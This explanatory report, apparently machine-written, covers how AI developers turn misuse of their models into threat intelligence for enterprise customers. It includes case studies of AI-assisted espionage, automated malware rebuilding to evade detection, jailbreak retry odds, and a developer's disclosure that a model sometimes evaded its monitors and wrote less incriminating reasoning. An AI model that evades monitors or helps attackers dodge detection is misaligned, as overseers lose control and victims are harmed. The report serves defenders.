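# Sharing Threat Intelligence from AI Developers with Enterprise Customers

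## Threat intelligence and the parties who exchange it

Threat intelligence is evidence about attackers, their methods and their targets, analysed so that a defender can act on it. Most companies get it from security vendors, which see attacks on many customers at once. Since 2024, companies that train and offer advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have become a second source. These AI developers can watch attackers using their models, and they learn early what a new model can do in an attack. An enterprise customer is an organisation that buys AI or security products and has to defend its own systems. How much threat intelligence helps such a customer depends on the type of intelligence, who holds it and how far they may share it.

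### Indicators, behaviour and assessments

NIST (2017), the US standards institute, uses "threat information" to mean anything that might help an organisation protect itself against a threat or detect an attacker's activity. The term covers indicators, which are technical traces suggesting that an attack is coming, under way or already over, and tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), which describe how an attacker behaves. Planners also need something more general, a strategic assessment of where attacks are heading.

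A North Korean group that Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet spent 2023 emailing experts on North Korea. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) reports that the group posed as universities and non-governmental organisations and tried to get the experts to reply with their views on foreign policy. If one of those emails came from a domain one letter away from a real university's, that domain would be an indicator of compromise. A customer could load it into a mail filter within minutes and search old mail for it, but it would lose most of its value once the group registered another.

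Posing as an academic and asking for a reply is an attacker behaviour that can continue even after the group changes domains. A defender who knows about it can warn the few employees whom the group is likely to approach. Microsoft's strategic assessment was that language models appeal to groups whose attacks rely on deceptive messages tailored to the target's job, because the models are good with languages. Although mail filters can't use that assessment, a head of security can act on it, for instance by dropping training that teaches staff to recognise fake messages by their clumsy English.

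AI probably makes indicators go out of date even faster. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to disguise a tunnelling tool called Chisel from Windows Defender. When the first attempts failed, the agent provided other ways to hide it. Every rebuilt file has a new fingerprint, so a list of old fingerprints catches less and less, even though the behaviour, tunnelling out of a network, stays the same.

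Defenders describe attackers' behaviour using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. A tactic is an attacker's aim at some stage of an attack, such as getting in or avoiding detection, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Each technique has a number, such as T1566 for phishing, so a developer, a vendor and a customer who have never spoken can tell that they mean the same thing. The customer can also check whether its detection rules cover that technique.

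The ATT&CK catalogue does not fully cover attackers' use of AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) matched each of 13,873 observations of malicious activity on Anthropic's service to ATT&CK. But the most dangerous attacker they had seen, an espionage group that Anthropic reported in November 2025, used 30 techniques, fewer than several attackers they rated low-risk. The group stood out because it used software that let the model chain the stages of an attack together and choose the next step without a human, and ATT&CK has no technique number for this. Microsoft proposed nine techniques specific to language models in 2024, and Anthropic is now discussing changes with MITRE.

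### What an AI developer can offer

Misuse intelligence is what a developer learns from investigating malicious use of its models, including who the attackers seem to be, what they asked for and which tools they built. It informs decisions about detection, such as what to search the logs for, what to block and which staff to warn this week.

Capability information is what a developer or an outside tester knows about the cyber tasks a model can perform, at what cost and how reliably. It need not involve an attacker. It helps a company plan how fast it must install software fixes, which ageing systems it can keep using, and where to spend next year's security budget. In an early example, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) reported that GPT-4 offered attackers only limited, incremental help beyond what public tools without AI could already do.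 A company that read this in February 2024 had a fair reason to leave its plans unchanged, but that reason no longer holds. By June 2026, Guru and colleagues were describing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as able to find and exploit software flaws at a level approaching that of the most skilled human researchers.

A vulnerability finding is a report of one specific software flaw, here usually one that a model found, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. A company that runs the affected product must quickly decide whether to fix it, shield it or switch it off. The finding is useless to a company that does not run the product. Until a fix exists, it is also the most dangerous kind of threat intelligence to share, because an attacker can use it as readily as a defender.

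Similar labels elsewhere can refer to different kinds of information. *FMF Information Sharing*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes an agreement that its member firms signed in March 2025 to exchange information on "vulnerabilities", "threats" and "capabilities of concern". The vulnerabilities are weaknesses of AI models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards), and the threats are attempts to access or manipulate the models. A bank that wants to know whether its remote-access software has a security flaw would learn little from either. Only the capabilities category, which includes offensive cyber abilities, matches what an enterprise customer needs, but the agreement covers exchange among the developers.

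### Who sees which part of an attack

A developer can see the requests, uploaded files and model answers on its own service. OpenAI could see Emerald Sleet's accounts looking for experts on defence issues in the Asia-Pacific region and drafting text. It could not see what happened to the text afterwards, so OpenAI and Microsoft both qualified their descriptions of it. OpenAI wrote of content that "could be used in phishing campaigns", and Microsoft wrote of content that would likely be used for spear-phishing, which is phishing aimed at chosen individuals. Neither company linked a draft to an email that reached anyone.

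A security vendor can see its customers' devices, mail and networks. It can notice the same phishing message arriving at twenty companies, trace the servers behind it and link them to a group it already knows. In early 2024, Microsoft was tracking more than 300 such groups. A vendor normally can't see the conversation in which someone used a model to draft the message, or what happens at companies that use other security vendors.

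The customer's own logs show who opened a malicious email, who replied, and which account later signed in from an unusual location. This evidence establishes how much harm the attack did, and often only the customer has all of it. But a single company cannot tell from its logs whether the attacker targeted it specifically or sent the same email to thousands of recipients.

Anthropic's figures suggest that a developer sees some stages of an attack much more than others. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop attack capabilities, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers rely on models mainly in the early stages. That may well be right, but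 the figures cover only the use of Claude, so someone who wrote malware with Claude and then moved through the network with a different model is counted only in the first figure. They also chose only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to map.

An AI developer sees more of an attack when the attacker uses its model to carry out the intrusion. In the extortion case from Anthropic's August 2025 report, Claude Code scanned for weak remote-access systems, harvested passwords, sorted the stolen data and wrote ransom notes demanding between $75,000 and $500,000. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations, and Anthropic could follow nearly all of it because so much of it ran through Claude Code. In such a case, the developer might know of a breach before the victim does.

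Attackers do not keep to one product, though. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes operators, apparently from China, who seem to have used or tried to use models from both OpenAI and another American lab. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that by October, OpenAI was finding attackers who combined models increasingly often. The February 2026 edition adds that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. An attacker who downloads a model and runs it on private hardware leaves no usage record with any developer.

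Google is better placed than most to track AI threats because it is both an AI developer and a security vendor, though it cannot see activity on a rival's service. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on data from Gemini, Google's own model, and on the work of Mandiant, its incident response business.

Companies have reason to pool threat intelligence because their investigations can overlap. The disclosures of February 2024 began when Microsoft, which had been watching the attackers' infrastructure, passed what it saw to OpenAI. OpenAI then looked for matching misuse of its service. When Anthropic investigated North Koreans who took remote technology jobs under false pretences, it found some of the accounts through public reporting and more through private exchanges with partners. Companies can also discover an overlap late. Anthropic's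 *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi and notes that Microsoft had published on the same method in July.

Enterprise customers have no obvious place in these exchanges. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists governments, threat intelligence partners and the public as the groups with whom the company shares findings when relevant. Buying Claude does not by itself make a company a threat intelligence partner. Customers who are not partners have to rely on what Anthropic publishes, or on a vendor or industry body that can pass on more.

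### Labels, industry bodies and disclosure

Whoever passes intelligence on needs to know how far it may travel. The usual answer is the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. FIRST released version 2.0 in August 2022. *System for classifying sensitive information*, a copy of Wikipedia's article on the protocol, and doc.surf's *Traffic Light Protocol* give the meanings as follows:

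| Label | Who may have the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Named recipients only, for example the people in a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, where they need to know |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation only |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community (by default, people who work in cybersecurity), but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone; version 1.0 called this WHITE |

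For enterprise customers, the important distinction is between the two AMBER labels. If a developer sends a security vendor a warning marked AMBER, the vendor may pass it to the clients who need it, but a warning marked AMBER+STRICT must stay within the vendor's organization. A recipient who wants to share a warning more widely than its label allows must first get the source's explicit permission. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* has included this rule since version 1.0.

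An information sharing and analysis centre, or ISAC, is a membership body through which one industry exchanges threat information. Finance and healthcare each have one. Packt's *Threat intelligence sharing* explains that if members know the techniques attackers use against their industry, attackers will find it harder to victimise them one at a time. For this purpose, descriptions of attackers' behaviour are more useful than indicators such as domain names, because two banks can easily face the same technique but may never see the same domain.

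Coordinated disclosure governs how vulnerability findings are shared. The finder tells the software's maintainer privately and publishes after a fix is ready or a deadline, commonly 90 days, has passed. Customers running the flawed product would like to know on the first day, but each additional person who knows makes a leak more likely.

### Developer reports since 2024

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI published matching reports on five state-affiliated groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used OpenAI's models for routine work such as translating technical papers, fixing code and researching satellite communications, and OpenAI had closed their accounts. Microsoft wrote that the two companies had found no significant attacks using the models they monitored closely, but that it was publishing to expose early moves by well-known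 attackers. It also promised to notify other AI providers when it detected attackers on their services.

AI developers' threat reporting became regular in 2025. Google published an analysis in January, OpenAI issued reports in February, June and October, and Anthropic did so in March, August and November. The findings also became more serious. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers were no longer using AI only for productivity gains and were deploying new AI-enabled malware in live operations. Google published further editions in February, May, September and November 2026, the last titled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold".

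The direction is clear enough, but the reports are a poor measure of its pace, because developers tend to write up their most striking cases and have become better at finding them. The closest to a measurement is from Guru and colleagues, who found that the share of accounts they scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their study year to 56% in the second. They note that improved detection may explain part of the rise. Not all of this material is meant for companies. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) deal with propaganda, which gives a network defender little to act on.

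Calls for closer exchange have grown alongside the reports. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) covers an August 2026 open letter urging security and technology companies to share threat intelligence with one another. The letter also asked governments to strengthen the channels for sharing intelligence that defenders can act on.

Publishing more often would meet only part of that demand. A report that appears every few months suits attacker behaviour and strategic assessments, which stay useful. It works badly for indicators, because by publication the developer has usually closed the attacker's accounts and the attacker may well have moved to new domains. In the 2025 extortion case, Anthropic sent technical indicators privately to what it called key partners, so a customer's chance of receiving them in time depended largely on whether its suppliers were among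 those partners.

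## How developers turn misuse of their models into threat intelligence

An AI developer's threat report begins with accounts that have broken its rules. Anthropic divides its response into six steps: detecting suspicious activity, investigating it, attributing it, disrupting it, strengthening safeguards and sharing what it has learned. OpenAI's published cases follow much the same order. Some evidence is lost at each step, so customers read about only a small part of the misuse.

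### From a suspicious account to a finding

Developers use traffic on their own services and tips from outside to draw up a list of accounts to investigate. Anthropic sorts the traffic partly with classifiers, programs that flag requests for things like ransomware. Classifiers inevitably flag some innocent people, because a penetration tester, whom a company pays to attack its own systems, asks for much the same help as a criminal. Guru and colleagues describe a verification programme through which Anthropic lets such defenders keep working. Tips from other companies can be more precise. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) traces the investigation of a fraud ring in Cambodia to a lead from WhatsApp.

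Investigators then review what the flagged accounts asked for and how the model responded, and describe the operation, including its targets, tools, servers and methods. These records can be unusually revealing because attackers have to tell the model what they want. Anthropic could see a Chinese-speaking espionage group target about fifty organisations while the group's AI agents searched network appliances for unknown flaws around the clock. The group used one workflow to find more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. A vendor investigating a victim's network would see only the flaws the group chose to use.

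To attribute misuse, investigators compare their evidence with what other companies have published and assign a name or label with some degree of confidence. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) covers accounts whose activity overlapped with groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. At least one account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. In a companion case study on Korean-language malware, OpenAI noted that its indicators overlapped with a report by Trellix, another security firm, on attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions. Both links depended on earlier reports by others, so this method works best for groups that security vendors already know.

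Attribution is also getting harder. Anthropic warns that an operation's sophistication no longer indicates who is behind it, because AI lets one person run campaigns that used to need a skilled team. The account holder may also not be the person making the requests. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties using stolen API keys, the credentials a company's software uses to call a model, and mixed the requests with those of the keys' legitimate owners. Anthropic also found that Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, had been forwarding its customers' requests to Claude without telling them, so some of the people whose activity Anthropic could see thought they were using a different company's model.

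Developers usually disrupt misuse by banning the accounts involved, but attackers sometimes lose access only briefly. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, which was training its own models on Claude's answers. Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A ban also stops the developer from observing the operation. Investigators who waited might learn the next target, but current victims would suffer more harm in the meantime.

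The developer uses the findings to improve its safeguards. Guru and colleagues report that after the 832-account study, Anthropic retrained its detection on the techniques used by the most dangerous accounts. It also began blocking some requests to its most capable models as they arrive, such as those for mass data theft. These changes protect the developer's service more than its customers, because an attacker can switch to another model. Anthropic saw employees of Zhipu, another Chinese developer, give up trying to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. They switched to an older Claude model and a rival American model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

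In the last step, sharing, developers send private notices to governments and industry partners and, some months later, publish a report. In a few cases they also send a direct warning, as when Anthropic contacted victims of the ShinyHunters extortion group, which it tracks as GTG-50014.

### GTG-20006 and the hotel Wi-Fi attacks

The longest cyber case in Anthropic's September 2026 report is about a Russian espionage operation that the company calls GTG-20006. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for an attacker who misuses AI. The operators used Claude at every stage, from choosing targets and registering domains to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They built workflows that ran much of the campaign automatically, and they stepped in mainly to refine the instructions.

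Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations as targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and defence companies. The attackers copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components and spent several days reverse-engineering stolen software for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* described a campaign that "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes planning and reconnaissance as well as live attacks. A company on such a list should search its systems, but it has not necessarily been breached.

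For most companies, the attacks on hotel Wi-Fi are the important part of the case, because an employee could run into them while staying at the same hotel as a Ukrainian official. The attackers broke into at least three suppliers that run guest Wi-Fi and changed their DNS records, which tell a device where on the internet to find a site. Guests who connected then reached the attackers' servers, which showed them fake error messages or updates meant to make them install malware, a trick known as ClickFix.

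Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch*, published on 31 July 2026, describes the same method. The title refers to captive portals, the sign-in pages that hotels and conference centres show guests before letting them online. Microsoft had been watching the hotel attacks since early May. It calls the attackers Storm-2945 and considers them part of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Its reasons include technical similarities to earlier Midnight Blizzard phishing, the same way of stealing email and similar victims.

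Anthropic worded its attribution more cautiously than Microsoft did, as "consistent with public reporting" that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard. Its direct evidence was a Russian-speaking operator with the handle "JackPoterz", whose methods and targets fitted Russian state espionage. Anthropic published six weeks after Microsoft, but the companies were already in contact, and Microsoft thanks both Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation. The two attributions are therefore not independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

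Microsoft gave customers more to load into a security product. Its table lists twelve indicators, each with the date it was first seen: four domains that imitate Microsoft 365 addresses, six server addresses and two file fingerprints. Microsoft also supplied ready-made searches for its own security products. Anthropic also published a list of indicators and named five pieces of Windows malware (PowerChrome, WUEngine, Shadow C2, MiniPlasma and CloudSyncSvc), an Android surveillance tool called GiftDrop and a chain of iPhone exploits called DarkSword.

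Microsoft uses none of those names in its report and calls the two main Windows programs CornFlake and ChocoShell. CornFlake gives an attacker lasting control of a computer, and ChocoShell steals passwords and the tokens that keep a user signed in. A customer who wants to combine the two reports has to match the malware by what it does. CornFlake installs itself under the name "Cloud Sync Service", so it is probably what Anthropic calls CloudSyncSvc.

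Both reports are still worth reading because Anthropic's filled gaps in Microsoft's. In July, Microsoft was still investigating how the attackers had got into the hotel networks. It had noticed similar equipment at many of the venues and suspected that the attackers had reached a shared service, which Anthropic's account of the three Wi-Fi suppliers confirms. Microsoft had only indications of attacks on Android phones and did not mention iPhones, so a company that read only its report might have protected its laptops but not its iPhones. Microsoft also found comments in ChocoShell's code that referred to its own detection rules, and thought the author might have used AI, while Anthropic could see the AI being used.

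### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Customers cannot tell from a case like GTG-20006 how common its methods are. The best source on that so far is the study by Guru and colleagues, some of whose results Verizon included in its 2026 report on data breaches. Anthropic found the study's 832 accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The researchers summarized each account's activity, identified the tactics and techniques, and matched them to version 18 of MITRE ATT&CK. Together, the accounts covered all 14 of the catalogue's tactics and 482 of its techniques, counting sub-techniques.

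Guru and colleagues also gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, called ARiES. The score adds three components: how threatening the actor seems, how much the model contributed to the harm, and how much damage the actor did or could do. The usual formula for cyber risk multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the result zero. Suppose an account has used Claude to build working malware but has no known victim, and it gets hypothetical scores of 30 for threat, 30 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact. Multiplying these gives 0, while adding them gives 60. They chose addition because they want investigators to notice such an account before it has a victim. The drawback is that a high score does not mean an attack is likely to succeed.

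An attacker's technical skill and number of techniques were both weak predictors of the risk score, though security teams often judge attackers by them. Skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score and the number of techniques a correlation of 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match. The median account used 16 techniques, which Guru and colleagues think might have suggested a well-resourced group five years earlier. The product misused was also a poor guide to risk, since 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code and the rest were about as risky.

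The riskiest accounts more often used Claude for hands-on work inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that used it for lateral movement (spreading from one compromised computer to others) averaged a risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Stealing passwords stored in a computer's memory or on its disk and planting web shells (small scripts that let an attacker control a server remotely) were each three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole sample. Phishing was about equally common among high- and low-risk accounts. The scoring method may explain part of this pattern, because it tends to give more points for impact to attackers who are already inside a network.

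The study's best-known result, the rise from 33% to 56% in the share of accounts at medium risk or above, has a similar problem. The mix of techniques changed only a little over the same period. Searching a network for user accounts became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2%, while developing attack tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The median number of techniques stayed at 16. If many accounts were just below the threshold for medium risk, a small change in behaviour could have moved many of them above it. Average scores for the two halves of the year would be a better guide. Risk probably did rise, since the techniques that became more common are ones an attacker uses after breaking in, but the result does not mean that attackers became 1.7 times as dangerous.

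A more basic bias is that the sample includes only attackers who used Claude, got caught and left a detailed record. Careful attackers who hid behind stolen keys or split their work into innocent-looking pieces are probably under-represented. Users of Claude Code may be over-represented, because an agent that runs commands leaves a fuller record than a chat about malware. The study also treats each account as one actor, so a criminal with five accounts could be counted five times. The study gives a good picture of what detected attackers want from Claude, but it can't be used to estimate what share of all attackers use AI or how often their attacks work.

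### How Google's and OpenAI's reports compare

Google and OpenAI both publish reports on AI misuse, but Google's are much more useful to network defenders. Google Threat Intelligence Group publishes a tracker every two to four months that covers attackers' use of Gemini and other companies' AI tools, drawing on Mandiant's investigations.

*AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported on the 8 September edition. Two days later, Anthropic published much the same conclusion about small groups and state-level attacks. Because Google has sources that Anthropic lacks, this agreement deserves more weight than the one between Microsoft and Anthropic on CaptiveCrunch. However, Google and Anthropic both have something to sell. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announces the November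 finding of a shift to autonomous attacks alongside a Google product that defends against them.

OpenAI's latest misuse report, published on 8 October 2026, covers two propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to help run a fake research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) adds that they also used it to create fake leaked documents. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they mainly used it to write reports to an unknown superior. Reading these gave OpenAI a rare inside view of the operation, although the operators had good reason to exaggerate their success to a boss.

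OpenAI has also moved towards shorter reports on single cases, such as *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August. This format could let a company publish sooner, but so far it has given network defenders little. Most of the nine posts from August and September 2026 on OpenAI's *Security* page are about the cyber abilities of its models or about giving defenders access to them. Only one reports disrupting misuse by outsiders, and it concerns attempts to copy OpenAI's models.

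| | Anthropic, September 2026 | Google's tracker | OpenAI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven kinds of harm, including cyberattacks | Attackers' use of Gemini and other AI tools | Two propaganda campaigns that used ChatGPT |
| Use to a network defender | Detailed cases, malware names and indicators | Trends and new malware across many attackers | Very little |
| Delay before publication | Ten days to nine months after Anthropic stopped the activity | Six weeks to four and a half months for the February 2026 edition | About five months for one act that the operators dated to May |

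The delays are approximate because developers seldom give the date they first noticed an operation. OpenAI, for example, wrote on 31 July 2026 that it had disrupted the Cambodian fraud ring "earlier this year". Without the date of first detection, a customer's security team does not know how far back to search its logs.

### What developers cannot see

Developers cannot see how people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. Nobody can measure how much attackers rely on these models, but using them for attacks is becoming easier. Anthropic notes that free attack frameworks such as PentAGI now reproduce much of the software that a suspected state-sponsored group had to build for itself in 2025. One Russian-speaking criminal in the September report ran an open-source attack platform through a gateway on a local machine, which can make it easy to switch models.

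A similar gap appears when attackers also use rival services, even if the developer has caught them. OpenAI found a propaganda operation, probably Russian, using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video model. OpenAI could read the prompts but not see the videos. When an attacker splits a cyberattack across services, one developer may see the malware and another the phishing emails, with neither having enough to recognise a campaign.

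Developers also cannot go back and examine traffic they do not keep. Some business contracts require a developer to delete prompts and answers quickly, or never to store them. Automatic checks can still block a bad request as it arrives, but an investigator who receives a tip a month later has nothing to search. Customers have good reasons to want these terms, but a thief who steals such a customer's API key might get the same privacy.

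Because of these gaps, customers should be careful about what they conclude when a developer reports no misuse of a model. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos, its strongest models, and partly credits their safeguards. But attackers still had capable models. Every cyber case in the same report involved weaker versions of Claude, which some attackers used to break into government agencies and airlines.

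Security vendors can fill part of the gap because they see attacks regardless of which model helped prepare them. However, they have trouble recognising the model's role. Microsoft had a complete copy of ChocoShell but could say only that its author "might have leveraged AI-assisted code generation". It based this on the code's tidy style and explanatory comments, which a careful human programmer could also produce.

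### Why descriptions of behaviour last longer than indicators

GTG-20006 routinely used AI agents to evade security products. The agents checked whether any product had started to detect the group's malware and, if one had, changed and rebuilt the malware until no product detected it. The attackers then put the new version on disposable servers. Some of the malware also blocked updates to the detection rules on a victim's computer, so even a quick response from a vendor would not help a machine that was already infected.

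Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now evade detections faster than defenders can write them, "at least in theory". It gives no figures for how long a rebuild took or how often one succeeded, but Microsoft's evidence supports the conclusion. Microsoft saw the attackers changing CornFlake rapidly and found the control panel they used to run the campaign. The panel had a setting that scrambled the names inside each new copy of the program, which would give every copy a different fingerprint. It could also send a new list of servers to all the infected computers at once.

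Others besides Russian spies are also interested in evasion. Guru and colleagues found that 84.4% of the accounts in their study had used Claude for some form of defence evasion, more than for any other tactic. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported on malware that changes its behaviour while running.

Microsoft's searches and advice for customers make it possible to compare types of evidence within a single campaign. What counts is how much work an attacker would have to do to make each one useless:

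| What the defender looks for or blocks | What the attacker must do to get round it |
|---|---|
| The fingerprint of a CornFlake file | Rebuild the file, which AI agents can do unaided |
| A known server address or domain | Rent another server or register another domain |
| A Windows service called "Cloud Sync Service" | Choose another name |
| A new program file within two minutes of joining Wi-Fi that has a sign-in page | Delay the download, or find another way to reach hotel guests |
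| Any sign-in by device code | Give up this form of phishing |

Device codes let people sign in on devices such as televisions, where typing a password is awkward. The user enters a short code on another device, and that signs the television in. In the hotel attacks, the attackers started a sign-in themselves and persuaded guests to enter the resulting code on Microsoft's real page, which signed the attackers in to the guests' accounts. A list of fake domains does not help much against this attack, because victims enter the code on a real page.

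Behavioural evidence also picks up harmless files. Many appear within two minutes of a device joining a hotel network, and Microsoft warns customers that its search will find some of them. Somebody has to check the results, which is hard for a company with a small security team. Attackers can also study behavioural rules and work around them. ChocoShell, for instance, avoids a pattern of web requests that Microsoft's products treat as suspicious. Behavioural rules still stay useful for longer than fingerprints, but narrow rules about how a program runs will fail sooner than broad ones about what the attacker needs to achieve.

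Companies can use old indicators to find past intrusions. Of the twelve indicators that Microsoft published on 31 July, the newest had been in use for eight days and the oldest since 27 February. Blocking the oldest address in August may have achieved little, but a company that searched five months of logs for it could have discovered a break-in from the spring. For such a search, the date an address was first seen is almost as valuable as the address itself.

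By the time Anthropic published its list of indicators in September, GTG-20006 may have replaced every file and server on it, but customers could still act on knowing that the group was attacking hotel guests through Wi-Fi suppliers. They could give travelling staff mobile hotspots and block device-code sign-in wherever nobody needs it, as Microsoft recommends. Neither measure depends on knowing which domain the attackers will register next.

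## What customers can be told about a model's cyber capabilities

Misuse reports describe past attacks, often carried out with older models. Capability information can reach customers sooner, because developers test a model before they release it. OpenAI's Astra models are the best-documented case so far. OpenAI warned the public about GPT-6 Astra on 7 August 2026 and released it on 3 September. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published tests of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

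### From benchmark scores to release dates

A developer can tell customers about seven aspects of a model's cyber capabilities. For each, it has a reason to withhold some details, usually that they would help attackers or competitors.

| What a developer can disclose | What a customer can infer | What the developer may keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark results | How fast models are improving at one type of task | The tasks and solutions, which attackers could copy and future models could memorise |
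| Simulated network attacks | Whether a model can link the stages of an intrusion without help | Working attack tools and full records of the attack |
| Expert testing | Whether a model can break real, well-protected software | The product and the flaw, at least until a fix exists |
| Cost per task | Which attackers could afford it, and how often they could try | Its own running costs, which interest competitors |
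| Risk thresholds reached | That the developer thinks the model needs stronger safeguards | Borderline results and internal disagreements |
| Safeguards | How hard it is to misuse the public version | The jailbreaks that worked and the exact point at which the model refuses |
| Expected release date | How long there is to prepare | The date, which competitors could plan around |

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored the same way for every model. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gives benchmark results for capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text. Scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. A customer could infer that models were improving within months, but not that the newer model would break into 76% of real systems,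 because designers build a way into each challenge.

A model can also score highly because the answers were in its training data, a problem known as contamination. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working exploits for known flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company was concerned that contamination might have affected the result, so it built a second version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on an Italian technology site, reports a score of 39.0% on the newer set. The lower figure is more relevant to a company deciding how quickly to install browser updates, since attackers will also be working from recent disclosures.

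During the same test, GPT-6 Astra found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI published the number of flaws but no details, because it was still informing the maintainers. It also says the published results reflect the access it gives vetted defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Someone with an ordinary account would get less help, so customers need to check which version of a model a score applies to.

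Expert testing uses targets closer to the systems a company has to defend. OpenAI's testers had GPT-6 Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Against the browser, the model built an attack that began when the browser opened a web file, escaped the sandbox that separates web pages from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI names neither product, so a customer learns that software of this kind can be compromised but not which of the products it uses may be vulnerable.

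Outside testers can publish figures that the developer did not choose. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, partly on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of Irregular's easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 14%, 15% and 17%, and neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that human ideas of difficulty are a poor guide to what a model can do. The weaknesses that a security team considers easiest to exploit may therefore not be the first ones a model manages to exploit.

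Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 smaller tasks "at least once". This figure makes the model look more reliable than it is, because a task counts as solved even if the model fails nineteen times and succeeds once. But it may be the relevant figure for an attacker who can retry easily without being noticed.

Retrying also helps attackers get past safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made eight attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. The real odds are probably lower, because OpenAI also runs classifiers on the traffic and makes the model stricter with accounts that look risky. Safeguards slow attackers down, but customers should still plan for the possibility that some will get past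 them.

Developers sometimes also disclose weaknesses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. Customers that run Astra as an agent on their own networks therefore can't rely as much on reading its reasoning to check what it is doing.

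Customers get the least information about release dates. On 1 September, OpenAI would say only that GPT-6 Astra was coming "soon", and it released the model two days later. Developers probably keep dates private partly because of competition and partly because dates slip. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that OpenAI had already delayed the model by some weeks. The delay followed a test in July in which other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

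### The AI Security Institute's test of the Astra models

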